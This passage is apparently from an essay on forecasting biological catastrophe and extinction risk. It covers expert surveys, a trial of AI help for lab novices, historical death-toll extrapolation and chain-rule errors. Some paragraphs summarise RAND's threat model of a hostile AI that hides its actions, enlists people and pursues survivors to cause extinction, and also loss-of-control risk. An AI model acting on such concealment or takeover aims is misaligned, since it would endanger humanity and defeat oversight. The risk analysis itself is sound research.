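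The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked for estimates that assumed AI systems had reached various levels of ability. The median rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular known virus.

Half of all non-experts being able to make a virus is far more alarming than a model doing well on a written test, yet it got the lower figure. The gap is small and could be noise, but it suggests that people made rough guesses about a large increase rather than working out the consequences of each condition.

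The experts expected two safeguards to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An estimate that assumes both safeguards will be in place by 2028 should therefore be close to the baseline. Open models make that assumption less certain, and the institute's description of the same measures also mentions requiring frontier models to be proprietary.

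The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, which developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants hadn't expected a model to do so until after 2030. Should everyone now replace 0.3% with 1.5%?

To see what the two figures commit a forecaster to, write C for the condition that a model matches the virologists in time. The overall probability is an average over the cases where C happens and the cases where it doesn't:

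P(epidemic) = P(C) × P(epidemic given C) + P(not C) × P(epidemic given not C)

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% given C, and thinks C has a 10% chance. The first product is 0.15%, so the second must also be 0.15%, which makes the risk without C about 0.17%. If she thought C had a 20% chance, the first product alone would be 0.3%, and the risk without C would have to be zero. Anyone who holds both figures must think C fairly unlikely. (The medians of a group don't have to fit together in this way, because different people may supply them.)

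When C comes true, a forecaster who has learned nothing else should move to 1.5%, but people always learn something else. She may have chosen 1.5% because she imagined that a model able to troubleshoot like a top virologist could also coach a beginner through the work. If a model then passes the test and beginners still struggle, she has reason to go below 1.5%. She now needs the probability of an epidemic given C and everything else she has learned, which the survey didn't ask for.

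She could also have reason to choose a higher number. The condition came true about five years sooner than most participants expected, which may mean that other dangerous abilities will arrive early too. So the 1.5% is a starting point for a new estimate rather than an estimate of the current risk.

### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners can use information from the models. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. The non-profit Active Site ran it, and Righetti was a senior author of the paper. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

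A computer randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both had internet access, but one had all AI tools blocked, while the other could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally stop dangerous questions. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

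Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

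There is weak evidence that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect.

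The models of mid-2025 probably fell short of the 10-point gain in the GovAI scenario, at least on these tasks. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 better. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario allows three months rather than two and requires a complete procedure, while the trial broke the work into separate tasks and simplified some. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

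### How the forecasters responded to the result

The trial gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people's beliefs about biological risk respond to evidence. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and models |
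|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected the models to help much more than they did. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, which is surprising because they know the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, though, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one result.

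The same people also forecast the risk that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted that result most accurately.

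The change is small for people who had just learned that the models helped far less than they thought, perhaps because most of the outbreaks they had in mind don't involve novices. Accidents, states and trained scientists can all cause an outbreak without a novice learning to grow cells.

The hypothetical questions fit this explanation. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the group with models succeeded, against 5% of the other group. The median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in skill roughly doubled the risk. This could happen if novices accounted for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points and their contribution rose fivefold to 0.5, while the other 0.2 stayed the same. In the GovAI model, a roughly tenfold rise in laboratory success among the less trained groups produced a sevenfold rise in risk. That model leaves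 out accidents and state programmes, which would dilute the effect, and assumes more people will try.

This survey also bears on the puzzle about the virology test. Its first round took place after August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. If the earlier conditional forecasts had been a good guide, the median should have been near 1.5%, but it was still 0.3%. The participants weren't the same group, and some may not have known about the test result. Even so, people seem to expect a new ability to have a larger effect when they imagine it than they do once it has arrived.

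### Skill, intent and the historical record

The trial bears on a long argument about tacit skill, the knowledge people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. Some experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out laboratory procedures, even with supervision. If they are right, a chatbot can't help a beginner much. Participants in the trial often got wrong answers from the models in the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, apparently because watching somebody do the work taught them things that a written explanation didn't.

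Other experts replied that much of the evidence for tacit skill comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the procedures have become simpler since. People also vary a lot in talent. The model requires only 1% of graduates to succeed, so how hard the average student finds the work may not matter. The trial also offers some support for this view, because more than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, a task that supposedly depended on learning from a mentor. The results seem to be evidence against large uplift from mid-2025 models, but they don't show that a gifted minority would be unable to do the work.

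A stronger reason for low estimates is that few people intend to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause and don't try to kill as many people as possible. A contagious disease would also reach their own supporters, and Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Bombs are easier, and people tend to stick with methods they know. But a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about, and a few ideologies welcome mass death. The novelty of the method could also attract someone who wants to shock people.

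The chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is proportional to the number of people who would try to cause one, however much AI improves their skills. Increases in intent and skill also reinforce each other. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, but they passed 100,000 when he also raised the share who try to one in a million.

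No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, but that record is only weak evidence that the yearly chance is tiny. If the chance were 5.8% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 50 years. From 50 years without a case, we can therefore rule out a rate of 10% a year with some confidence, but we can't distinguish 0.15% from 1%, which is the range that matters here.

Records of attempts may omit plots that the police foiled quietly or that people abandoned. For one well-known poison, public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some experts told Righetti that the true number of people with the intention is above ten a year. Terrorism also comes in waves, and a heavily covered attack could inspire imitators, though the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS. Righetti expects that the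 share of people who try will remain harder to estimate than the other parameters, except perhaps for governments with secret intelligence. Better laboratory trials would narrow the estimate of skill but wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. AI systems had outperformed specialists on written tests before the trial began. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic reports that its Claude models exceed expert performance on several benchmarks, especially in molecular biology. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

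Companies have also tested trained people. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that accompanies a model's release) reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with an AI model scored 0.64 on a scale up to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the assessors didn't consider even the best plans fully viable. The trial involved only planning, so the laboratory problems that defeated the beginners couldn't arise. But it tested the group that accounts for most of the baseline risk in the GovAI model. That model's assumption that AI doubles the PhDs' laboratory success is little more than a guess.

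Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The forecasters in the follow-up survey expected that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated how soon models would match the virologists, which they expected to happen after 2030, and they expected the same generation of models to help beginners several times more than it did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, since newer systems make fewer errors with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using them.

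### From a yearly risk to Ada's entry probability

Ada needs a probability for the whole period to 2100. She can convert a yearly figure with the formula from the previous section if she assumes the risk stays constant for 75 years.

| Estimate | Events it covers | Per year | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without AI | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 11% |
| Righetti, AI scenario | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 1.05% | 55% |
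| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, virology test matched | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 1.5% | 68% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Any human cause, 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage | 0.2% | 14% |
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold uplift | Any human cause, 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage | 0.7% | 41% |

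The last column is a rough guide, because the survey questions covered only 2028. If the yearly risk stayed high for only a decade, until better defences reduced it, the total would be much lower than 55% or 68%.

Ada gives a 12% chance of any human-caused epidemic of her stated size, with or without AI. That is about 0.17% a year, a little below the median after the trial. If she set her death toll at 100,000, she would be slightly more optimistic than the typical respondent and far more optimistic than someone who accepts the GovAI scenario and expects it to last.

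A higher death threshold would lower the entry probability. If the GovAI model's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths follows a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the toll by ten), half of the epidemics kill more than a million people. Raising the threshold from 10,000 deaths to a million would then halve the yearly risk, and the AI scenario would give 33% by 2100 instead of 55%.

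## Estimating the chance that an epidemic ends in extinction

Ada's other biological number is her extinction conditional, the chance that an epidemic ends in extinction. Suppose she and Ben both set the death toll at 100,000, but she puts the conditional at 10% and he puts it at 1%. Both have little evidence for their estimates, less than for any other number in the branch.

No known epidemic has come close to the endpoint. The 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research. Some peoples have lost far more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population to European diseases. But the same loss worldwide would leave about 160 million people. Deliberate attacks have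 killed far fewer. The letter attacks of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest use of a bioweapon in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

Surveys don't show how likely an epidemic is to end in extinction. The forecasts of AI's effect in the previous section were for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, which is about one person in 80,000. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a newer survey of 272 experts, which gave a one-in-five chance, over five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. That isn't a forecast of epidemics, and a few million deaths would still be less than 0.1% of humanity.

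### Splitting the conditional into stages

One way to make the number easier to think about is to break it up. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention may stop a catastrophe from starting. If it fails, people may respond in time to keep the catastrophe from becoming global. If the response fails too, some people may survive and rebuild. Extinction requires all three layers to fail:

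p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global once it starts, and e is the probability that it then causes extinction. In Ada's table, c is the entry probability and g × e is the extinction conditional. "Global" means severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation, so an epidemic can reach every country, as COVID-19 did, without getting past the second layer.

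The split can show Ada and Ben where they disagree. If both think half of these epidemics would become global catastrophes, Ada must put e at 20% and Ben must put it at 2%. They can then discuss who would survive, with no reason to argue about quarantine or vaccines.

An epidemic grows in steps, which gives people several chances to respond. An early response does much more good than a late one. The last stage is difficult because a disease travels with people, yet it has to reach those who have little contact with anyone else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a pathogen killing 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To get below Ada's limit of 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

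A simple model shows what e depends on. Suppose there are 100 isolated communities of at least 5,000 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of escaping the epidemic. The chance that none escapes is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. With only 20 communities, it would be about 12%. But the communities might all fail to escape for the same reason, such as nobody closing the borders in time. If the chance of such a shared failure is 2%, then e is at least 2%, however many communities there are. Someone who thinks e is tiny therefore has to believe that a shared failure is very unlikely.

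Changing one factor can also change another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions, which might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment.

The chance that an epidemic ends in extinction also depends on which epidemics Ada averages over. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, the 90% range for deaths ends at 10 million, so epidemics of that kind add almost nothing to the risk of extinction. Suppose that out of 100 AI-assisted epidemics, 90 involve known pathogens and can't end in extinction. The other ten involve newly designed pathogens, and each has a 1% chance of ending in extinction. The average chance is 0.1%. Now suppose AI gets better at coaching beginners, and the number of epidemics from known pathogens triples to 270. The average falls to about 0.04%, even though the risk of extinction hasn't changed, because the same ten dangerous epidemics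 are now part of a total of 280.

If a forecaster reads that chatbots help beginners and raises the entry probability without revising the estimated chance that an epidemic ends in extinction, they will overstate the branch's contribution.

### Extrapolating from past death tolls

Researchers can also estimate the chance of extinction from historical death tolls. Deadlier epidemics are rarer, so they can measure how quickly the frequency falls as the toll rises and extend the trend to 100% of humanity. Vasco Grilo does this in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* He estimated the share of the world's population that epidemics killed in each year from 1500 to 2023, and fitted Pareto distributions to the worst years. In a Pareto distribution, every tenfold rise in the share killed makes years at least that deadly rarer by the same factor.

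A rough version of the calculation needs only three of his counts. Epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity in 161 of the 524 years, at least 1% in 14 and at least 10% in two. The count falls sevenfold between 1% and 10%. If it fell sevenfold again between 10% and 100%, the chance of extinction would be 2 / 7 / 524, or about 0.05% a year. But the count falls 11.5-fold between 0.1% and 1%, and starting from the 14 years and applying that drop twice, to reach 10% and then 100%, gives about 0.02% a year.

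Grilo repeated the fit with different cut-offs, and his estimates vary much more than this. Using years in which at least 1.31% of humanity died, he got a yearly chance of extinction of 0.08%. The chance fell to about one in a million with a cut-off of 7.3%, and to about 10^-34 with only the two worst years. He accepts that two years are far too few to support that last estimate.

The data have problems too. Nine of the ten worst years are in the sixteenth century, when European diseases were spreading through the Americas. Grilo assumes that the records from that century capture only about 6% to 8% of the deaths, so he multiplies the recorded deaths by more than ten. One commenter pointed out that no large population today has lived apart from everyone else's diseases. Another had analysed the same dataset and found that a curve with an upper cut-off fitted well, which makes extreme tolls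 much less likely. Grilo doesn't take the higher results literally either, since he guesses that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below one in ten billion.

A more basic flaw for Ada's purpose is that the curve ignores how hard the last survivors are to reach. On the curve with the sevenfold drop, a year in which epidemics killed at least 90% of humanity would have a 91% chance of killing everyone. This is because going from 90% to 100% is a small increase in deaths, even though it means going from 800 million survivors to none.

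An engineered pathogen might not follow the historical curve. Natural selection may work against diseases that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that no existing disease combines the worst properties of different diseases, but they worry that biotechnology could let someone combine them. This is a reason to expect engineered epidemics to be worse than the historical record suggests. But the share of humanity dying in epidemics has fallen over the five centuries, and biotechnology also helps people make vaccines.

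Millett and Snyder-Beattie avoid some of these problems by using attacks instead of natural epidemics. Earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons found that attacks become about three times rarer for every tenfold rise in casualties. At one attack a year, this gives a 0.0014% yearly chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people. They assume that one in ten of those attacks would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives a smaller figure, and the two add up to the 0.00019% a year that Aird lists.

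The same curve can give Ada a conditional for any death toll she chooses:

| Death toll that counts as entry | Chance that the toll passes five billion | Chance of extinction, if one in ten of those ends that way |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| 100,000 | 0.45% | 0.045% |
| 1 million | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 100 million | 14% | 1.4% |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 40% | 4% |

The conditional probability of extinction in the last row is nearly 300 times that in the first, though the forecaster's view of the world is the same in both. Two people who quote different conditional probabilities without giving a death toll may therefore not disagree. Raising the toll makes the entry event rarer by the same factor that it increases the conditional probability, so the branch contribution stays the same if Ada changes both probabilities. If she changes only one, the estimate is wrong.

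The 0.045% is still unreliable. Attacks with over a thousand casualties are exceptional, and the estimate extrapolates to five billion, which is five million times as many. Many of the attacks in the record also used weapons that don't spread from person to person, so their casualties can't grow the way an epidemic's can. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose the one-in-ten figure themselves, and they offer their results only as rough orders of magnitude.

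Another of their models, on pandemics that start with research on dangerous pathogens, required a direct estimate of the chance that such a pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe. They assumed one in 10,000, and called the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative.

### RAND's scenarios

A third approach is to describe how extinction could happen and look for whatever would prevent it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer et al., RAND, 2025) takes this approach. His team started from the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one. Nuclear war did not qualify. Deliberate changes to the climate came closer, because some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable.

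The result was less clear for pathogens. The RAND team judged that someone could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the attacker would have to infect or kill them some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report says the team couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk.

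The study gives Ada a reason not to write zero, but it doesn't help her choose between 0.01% and 10%. It also concerns a different attacker, a hostile AI system. RAND concluded that such a system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The last matters most here because the team thought that killing everyone would take further action after the collapse, which terrorists would be poorly placed to carry out.

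Critics of the study also argue mostly about the AI attacker. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system in permanent control of the world could take as many years as it liked to eliminate the survivors. That seems right, and it is a good argument for a high conditional probability of extinction in Ada's loss-of-control row, but it has no bearing on biological misuse.

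### Comparing forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The ratio between forecasts for two death tolls also gives some information about the conditional probability. The tournament superforecasters put the chance of pathogens leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive at 0.012%, which is about 0.7% of the 1.8% they gave for pathogens killing at least a tenth of humanity. For AI the same ratio is 18%, which fits the idea that an AI system, unlike a virus, could pursue the survivors.

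It is tempting to read the 0.7% as the superforecasters' conditional probability of extinction. But it's a ratio of two group medians, and it may not match the view of a single person in the group. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | A tenth of humanity dies | Extinction | Own conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Second | 2% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Third | 5% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
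| Median of the column | 2% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe gives a 1% chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. None of the three believes that figure, and the median of their own conditional probabilities is 0.4%.

The 1.8% also includes natural epidemics, which hardly anyone expects to end in extinction. If they made up half of it, the ratio for engineered pathogens would be 0.01% / 0.9%, or about 1.1%. (The 0.01% is the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens alone.)

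A few people have directly estimated the chance of extinction after a much worse disaster. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put it at one in ten after an attack that has killed more than five billion people. The 44 forecasters from an earlier section gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. These figures are consistent with 0.7% if epidemics that kill a tenth of humanity rarely go on to kill most of it. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one in ten, only about 7% could do so, while the power law for attacks gives 40%. Much of the gap between the methods comes from this chance that an epidemic goes on to kill most of humanity, which people discuss far less than the last survivors.

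Ada needs the chance of extinction given an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so she has to divide by something larger than 1.8%. The surveys in the previous section imply a 14% to 20% chance of such an epidemic by 2100, if the yearly risk stays constant. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.01% by this gives 0.05% to 0.07%. The tournament's biosecurity experts gave engineered pathogens about 1%, which gives 5% to 7%. The warning about medians applies even more strongly here, because the numerator and denominator of each ratio come from different people in different years. The ratios are still useful as a rough check on Ada's 10%, which is higher than the experts' figure and more than 100 times the superforecasters'.

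### The dispute over high estimates

Most of the argument about high numbers has been about Ord's 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Sceptics reply that five things would all have to happen:

1. A pathogen that could kill almost everyone would have to be biologically possible.
2. Technology would have to advance far enough this century for someone to make it.
3. Someone with the necessary skills would have to want to make it, and succeed in releasing it.
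4. Public health measures would have to fail.
5. Medicine would have to fail as well.

People who think an epidemic is unlikely to cause extinction have arguments at every step. Making a pathogen worse in one way may make it milder in another. Few groups want to kill everyone. Extinction would be prevented if even one country kept the disease out. Far more scientists work on curing diseases than on causing them, so defences should improve along with the technology for attack.

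The list is useful, but it doesn't settle how large the estimate should be. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the ones before, the product would be 3.1%, very close to Ord's 1 in 30. At 20% each it would be 0.03%, and at 10% each 0.001%. (The next section discusses whether long lists like this bias an estimate downwards.) The steps also depend on one another. Someone able to design a pathogen from scratch would presumably try to defeat existing vaccines, so medicine is more likely to fail in the cases that reach the fifth step. For this reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would prevent 20% of deaths from ordinary attacks but reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%.

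The third step overlaps with Ada's entry probability. Once an epidemic has started, she no longer needs to ask whether anyone would cause one, but she still needs to ask whether the culprits wanted to kill everybody, which is a much rarer aim. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that is the usual example, is a doubtful case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it wanted biological weapons in order to cause extinction, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it planned to spare its own several thousand members.

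The philosopher David Thorstad objects instead that nobody has made the case for numbers as high as Ord's. Supporters could answer that publishing the details would help attackers. That may well be true, and it would explain why the public case is thin, but it gives readers no reason to believe 3% rather than 0.3%. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review partly supports Thorstad, because it finds that no robust probability is possible. It then simply reports Millett and Snyder-Beattie's view that the risk is extremely low alongside Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

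The lack of a good argument for 3% doesn't justify an estimate of 0.01%, though. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when an estimate is extremely low, doubt about it should usually raise it. Suppose Ben is 90% sure that the true conditional probability is 0.001%, and thinks there's a 10% chance that his reasoning is wrong and the answer is 1%. His overall figure should be about 0.1%, a hundred times his best guess. The argument is sound, but almost all of the 0.1% comes from the 1%, which Ben also made up, so a sceptic can fairly ask him to justify it.

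Ord's defenders also point out that he counts unrecovered collapse, so a proof that some people would survive doesn't refute him. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* makes its case for concern in the same way. Ord has said that for many risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes, he assumed a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction and had a 90% chance of recovery. Unrecovered collapse is then about as likely as direct extinction, so including it doubles the total.

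If he treated pandemics the same way, about half of his 1 in 30 would be direct extinction, or 1.7%, which is still about 140 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. So the reply is correct, but it explains very little of the disagreement. The sceptics also count humanity as extinct if its population is too small to sustain itself, which narrows the difference in definitions.

It is hard to estimate whether survivors would recover. The Black Death killed up to half the people in some parts of Europe, and civilisation there continued. An epidemic would leave farmland and buildings intact and more stored food for each survivor. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. But survivors might lose skills that modern life depends on, find that the easily mined resources have gone, or face a second disaster while weak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the chance of a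 permanent loss an open question, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a pandemic combined with other factors may be the most plausible biological route to extinction.

Ada can leave most of this aside, because her endpoint is a population under 5,000 by 2100. An epidemic that left a few million survivors wouldn't meet it, even if they never rebuilt their cities or their descendants died out in 2400. A forecaster who used Ord's endpoint would have to estimate the chance of recovery and would get a higher conditional probability than hers.

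### A range for the conditional

The methods give these figures for an epidemic that has already killed 100,000 people. The last row is Ord's figure adjusted to 2100, halved to exclude collapse, and divided by the same 14% to 20%.

| Basis | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption for pandemics that start with research | 0.01% |
| Power law for attacks, with extinction in one of ten of the worst cases | 0.045% |
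| Tournament superforecasters, divided by the survey forecasts | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Tournament biosecurity experts, divided by the survey forecasts | 5% to 7% |
| Ord, divided by the survey forecasts | 7% to 10% |

A defensible range spans three orders of magnitude, from about 0.01% to about 10%. The true figure could be lower, and would be practically zero if no pathogen could reach the last isolated communities. But to go far below 0.01%, a forecaster would need to be extremely confident about the limits of biology and about isolation working somewhere. The RAND team looked into both and did not reach that level of confidence. A figure above 10% would make Ada more pessimistic than Ord, whose estimate is already among the highest in print.

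Ben's 1% is well inside the range, and Ada's 10% is at the top. She can defend 10% only if she expects most AI-assisted epidemics to be unusually dangerous. If only a tenth of them involved newly designed pathogens, and the rest couldn't end in extinction, every designed pathogen would have to kill nearly everybody to reach 10%.

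## Multiplying the steps within the branch

Ada multiplies two probabilities to get her 1%, but each of them covers several steps. Somebody has to want to cause an epidemic, learn enough to make a pathogen, avoid the police and release the pathogen. The epidemic then has to spread despite the response and reach the last survivors. Ada could estimate a probability for each step and multiply them all.

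By the chain rule, the product is exact when each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the rule essential to any calculation of this kind because it accounts for dependence between events. She warns that assuming independence may greatly understate the probability of failure, and gives the example of a flood that hits every part of a system at once.

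### A chain of six stages

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a chain for biological attacks, in order to find a common level of risk at which every AI company would have to add safeguards. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and defined the probability of each stage given success in the earlier ones. Each probability was also specific to a type of attacker, such as a novice or an expert team.

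An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P(stage succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) ...

If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A forecaster who thought of only one route would enter 10%, making the whole product too low by a factor of 2.7. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat a simple product of single routes as a lower bound.

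Help from AI could matter most at the stages least likely to succeed. Perfect help with a stage that already has a 50% chance of success can only double the product, but with a stage that has a 2% chance it could multiply the product by fifty. Anterola and colleagues argue that AI has so far helped mainly with the stages that depend on information, while stages that need physical access or practised skill keep the overall probability low. They expect laboratory automation to weaken those barriers.

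They didn't put numbers on the chain, because they found the evidence too thin. The chain rule gives the right answer only if the probabilities are right, and nobody has measured them. Nor has anyone observed how often attackers complete the whole sequence, so an estimate can't be checked against outcomes. The closest thing to a test of the full chain is a series of trials by Anthropic, in which experts using one Claude model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. A later model seemed slightly less helpful, but the trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the difference could be noise.

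### When a few people have most of the skill

The most common mistake is to use an unconditional probability for a later step. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be attackers, each must pass two steps. The 900 who are unskilled have a 1% chance of passing each step, and the 100 who are skilled have a 50% chance at each.

| Group | At the start | Pass the first step | Pass both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
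| Unskilled | 900 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Skilled | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 59 | about 25 |

In the whole group, 5.9% pass the first step. If researchers tested a new group of 1,000 on the second step alone, 5.9% would pass that too. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.35% for the share who pass both steps, but the true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high.

Of the 59 people who pass the first step, 50 are skilled, so their average chance of passing the second is about 42.5%. Multiplying 5.9% by 42.5% gives the correct 2.5%. The error from multiplying unconditional rates grows with each extra step of the same kind. The product is 61 times too low with three steps and about 37,000 times too low with six.

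A forecaster can avoid the mistake by using the 42.5%, or by doing the calculation for each group separately and then adding the results. Righetti's model of lone attackers does the second, with separate rows for biology PhDs, graduates and everyone else. If he had used the average rate for all 220 million people at each step, his inputs would have given a yearly chance of an epidemic without AI of about 0.03% instead of 0.16%. The figure would have been lower because the model assumes that the PhDs, a tiny share of the total, are both more skilled and more inclined to try, and averaging each step separately leaves out that overlap.

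Dividing people into groups doesn't entirely remove the problem, because skill also varies within each group. This is why Righetti raised his figures for operational success. Anterola and colleagues make a similar allowance in their biological chain, but acknowledge that their separate model of cyberattacks leaves out the type of attacker and the correlation between stages.

### When an early step makes a later one less likely

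Dependence between steps can also make the simple product too high. Suppose an epidemic can end in extinction only if it kills many people in its first weeks and later reaches the most remote communities. The chance of heavy early deaths is 50%. If they happen, governments close their borders at once, and the disease has a 2% chance of reaching every remote community. If it spreads quietly instead, that chance is 10%. The overall chance of reaching every remote community is therefore 6%, and multiplying this by 50% gives 3%. The correct figure is 1%, because the 2% chance applies when early deaths are heavy.

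The unconditional chance of reaching every remote community is the average of the two, 6%. Multiplying 50% by 6% gives 3%, but the correct calculation is 50% × 2%, which is 1%. Here the mistake makes the risk look three times as large as it is.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) expects a similar effect in the loss-of-control branch. If AI systems caused serious but limited damage, people might recall products, pass laws and sign international agreements, which would make a worse failure less likely. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. He also lists reasons the response could fail, such as AI improving too fast for anyone to learn from the first incidents.

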